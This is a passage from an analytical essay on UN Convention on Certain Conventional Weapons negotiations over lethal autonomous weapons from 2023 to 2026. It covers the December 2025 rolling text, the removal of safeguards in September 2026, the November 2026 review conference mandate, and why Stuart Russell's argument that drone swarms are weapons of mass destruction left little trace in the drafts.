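Drafting stayed in Geneva. In November 2023 the CCW's members asked the GGE for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing for the New York consultations, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Supporters of a treaty could regard the result as a first draft, and opponents could reject that reading.

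### Numbers and scale in the draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on its *Rolling text* (2025). The version of 18 December 2025 does not mention mass destruction, swarms or terrorists, but several of its provisions would affect Russell's scenario.

The draft forbids using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which would outlaw the massacre Russell describes. But existing law already prohibits such a massacre, and a second prohibition is unlikely to deter someone planning one.

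Russell wants to stop production of the drones. The draft's clause on manufacturing and stockpiling, however, covers only weapons that "cannot be used in compliance" with the law of armed conflict. If a small drone could lawfully attack soldiers on a battlefield with no civilians, a government could make a million of them without breaking this rule.

The most relevant provision calls on states to limit the scale of an operation, including its duration, the area it covers and "the number of engagements" that the weapons can carry out on their own. Russell's argument requires a limit on scale, but the draft sets no maximum. The provision is meant to let the people responsible anticipate and control the effects, so a commander who was confident of the effects could choose a limit of 10,000 attacks. If an army applied the limit to each drone separately, it would not constrain single-use drones,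 which attack only once anyway.

Another measure would restrict the weapons to "military objects" inside a defined perimeter. Lawyers distinguish objects from people, so read literally, the measure would bar armies from using autonomous weapons against soldiers. That would be close to the ban on anti-personnel weapons that Russell has suggested. However, the measure appears in a list of things that states "should" do, and the drafters would probably have worded such an important clause much more clearly if they had meant it as a ban.

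### How the text lost its safeguards in September 2026

Diplomats had little time left to turn this draft into a treaty. In *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), Reaching Critical Will reported that 42 countries had made a joint statement in September 2025, and wrote that the group needed to advance to negotiations. The CCW's annual meeting two months later skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, but it set the dates for 2026.

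In March 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, admitted that governments would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement. Al-Monitor also noted that some European countries had recently left the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. This was a bad sign for a new ban, since these countries had given up a weapon and then decided they needed it. Support for negotiations still kept growing, and by August Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them members of the CCW.

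The group adopted its final report in early September, after its last session ran so late that the chair proposed to "stop the clock". NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours cutting the text in a closed session with the cameras off. Each side had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

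They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and that users take ethics into account. They also removed a rule that a person must verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The newspaper relied on three sources and on documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions. Austria gave a similar account in public, complaining that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

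The rule on verification mattered most for Russell's argument because it would have tied the size of an attack to the number of people checking targets. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticised the change because it might let machines kill without human control, harm more civilians and weaken accountability. She did not mention that it also removed the only limit on the size of an attack, a point the debate over the text had not focused on.

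In den Bosch still called the report "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he summarized what the states had agreed about the definition of the weapons, the law that applies to them, human control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention mass killing or armed groups.

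The Russian delegate told the same meeting that he saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. He thought the weapons had big advantages and that each state should decide for itself how to control them. Britain welcomed the report as "a significant milestone" and wanted the work to stay in the CCW. Türkiye had already said on record that the wording on human judgement did not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. On that reading, one person could release a large number of drones and let them operate unsupervised.

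### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story that The News International carried.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, according to Jurist. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The headline slightly overstates the count, which Jurist says includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

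This majority existed by 2017, when *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* put the number of states that wanted a binding instrument at more than 100, mostly because the Non-Aligned Movement had spoken for all its members. The number of supporters did not grow much over nine years of talks, but their support seems to have become firmer, since many were now ready to negotiate on a particular text.

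Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording changed over the final days. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". It also suggested that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

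That last change would have mattered a great deal to Russell if it had survived. Existing law governs who may be attacked and how, but it doesn't limit how many autonomous drones a country may own, so a treaty that only codified it would not limit stockpiles even if it bound every major power.

On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night the treaty's supporters made further concessions, accepting an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts and then dropping the presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

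Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped. The talks ended on 21 November with the CCW states agreeing to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE will do this work in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Delegates told one another informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. If that is true, the concessions on Friday night could not have kept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The mandate is to "elaborate" a text by consensus, which in practice will mean two years of negotiating it. The Russian objection still mattered because this mandate does not commit everyone to aim for a treaty, as a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have.

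### Switzerland and its critics

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result. He and the Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. He told reporters that multilateral diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a deeply divided world.

The mandate of the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons has grown more ambitious. In 2021 its task was to work out possible measures, in 2023 it was to draft elements of an instrument, and now it is to produce the instrument itself. But a non-binding code of conduct would also count as an instrument, so the United States and Russia gave up very little by agreeing to the current mandate.

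The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Max Tegmark of FLI called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, argued that armies were already using the technology in battle and that further delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

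Tegmark and the Swiss government agree that the consensus rule prevented a better result, but they disagree about whether the one reached is worth having. Løvold concludes that governments serious about regulation will now have to pursue it elsewhere, and Reuters reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready to consider that. Russia had said in September that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty would avoid Russia's veto, but Russia, one of the largest drone producers, would almost certainly not join.

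### Why the mass-destruction argument left so little trace

In November, supporters of a treaty said that existing law was not designed for machines that choose targets. Russia answered that existing law covers them, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Accounts of the conference do not report anyone arguing that the weapons could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb. FLI had paid for a film to make that argument, but the statement by Tegmark that Løvold quotes is about the consensus rule.

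The forum may partly explain the omission. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, which the UN's 1948 definition distinguishes from weapons of mass destruction. A delegate who persuaded the CCW that swarms were weapons of mass destruction might also have given it a reason to send the subject elsewhere. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 2025 draft doesn't mention terrorists or proliferation either, and the CCW's members were willing to mention both in 2019.

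Some governments may privately agree with Russell but not say so. Their diplomats needed every country's consent, and the disputed label "weapons of mass destruction" would have given opponents one more thing to object to. Russell writes that arguments based on merit play "at best a secondary role" in arms control and can hurt one's cause. Official texts therefore can't show how many diplomats he convinced.

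The provisions in the drafts are better evidence of what governments feared than the vocabulary. A government that feared attacks by 100,000 drones would probably ask for limits on production, a minimum drone size, or checks on customers who placed large orders, and it could do so without using the words "mass destruction". The December 2025 draft contains none of these measures. It covers testing, training, biased data, legal reviews and clear chains of command, which one would expect from people worried that an army will lose control of its weapons or hit the wrong target. If many governments had accepted Russell's argument, the draft should have included at least some measures against large-scale attacks.

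Governments have been more receptive to the argument about proliferation. Uganda and Pakistan raised it in 2017, the CCW's members included it in their principles in 2019, and the General Assembly repeated it in 2023. But a government can agree with Russell that the weapons will spread and still agree with Scharre about how many people they will kill.

### Russell's odds of a ban

Russell told Crowder in December 2017 that the odds of a ban within ten years were "less than 50/50". The CCW will almost certainly not produce one by December 2027, even if everything goes well, because its new mandate lasts until the end of 2028. Another forum could in theory be quicker, since governments took only 14 months to negotiate and sign the landmine treaty after Canada proposed it in October 1996. So far no government has started such a process for autonomous weapons.

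Russell's estimate looks right, but it was not very precise. The absence of a ban would fit a 45% chance of success as well as a 5% chance. He was more specific when Crowder asked which countries were most likely to obstruct the talks, and named Russia.

He thought other countries might adopt policies like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, one of the weaker steps he expected, and this has partly happened. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI, which dozens of countries endorsed. There has been no informal moratorium, at least not one that the armies in Ukraine observe.
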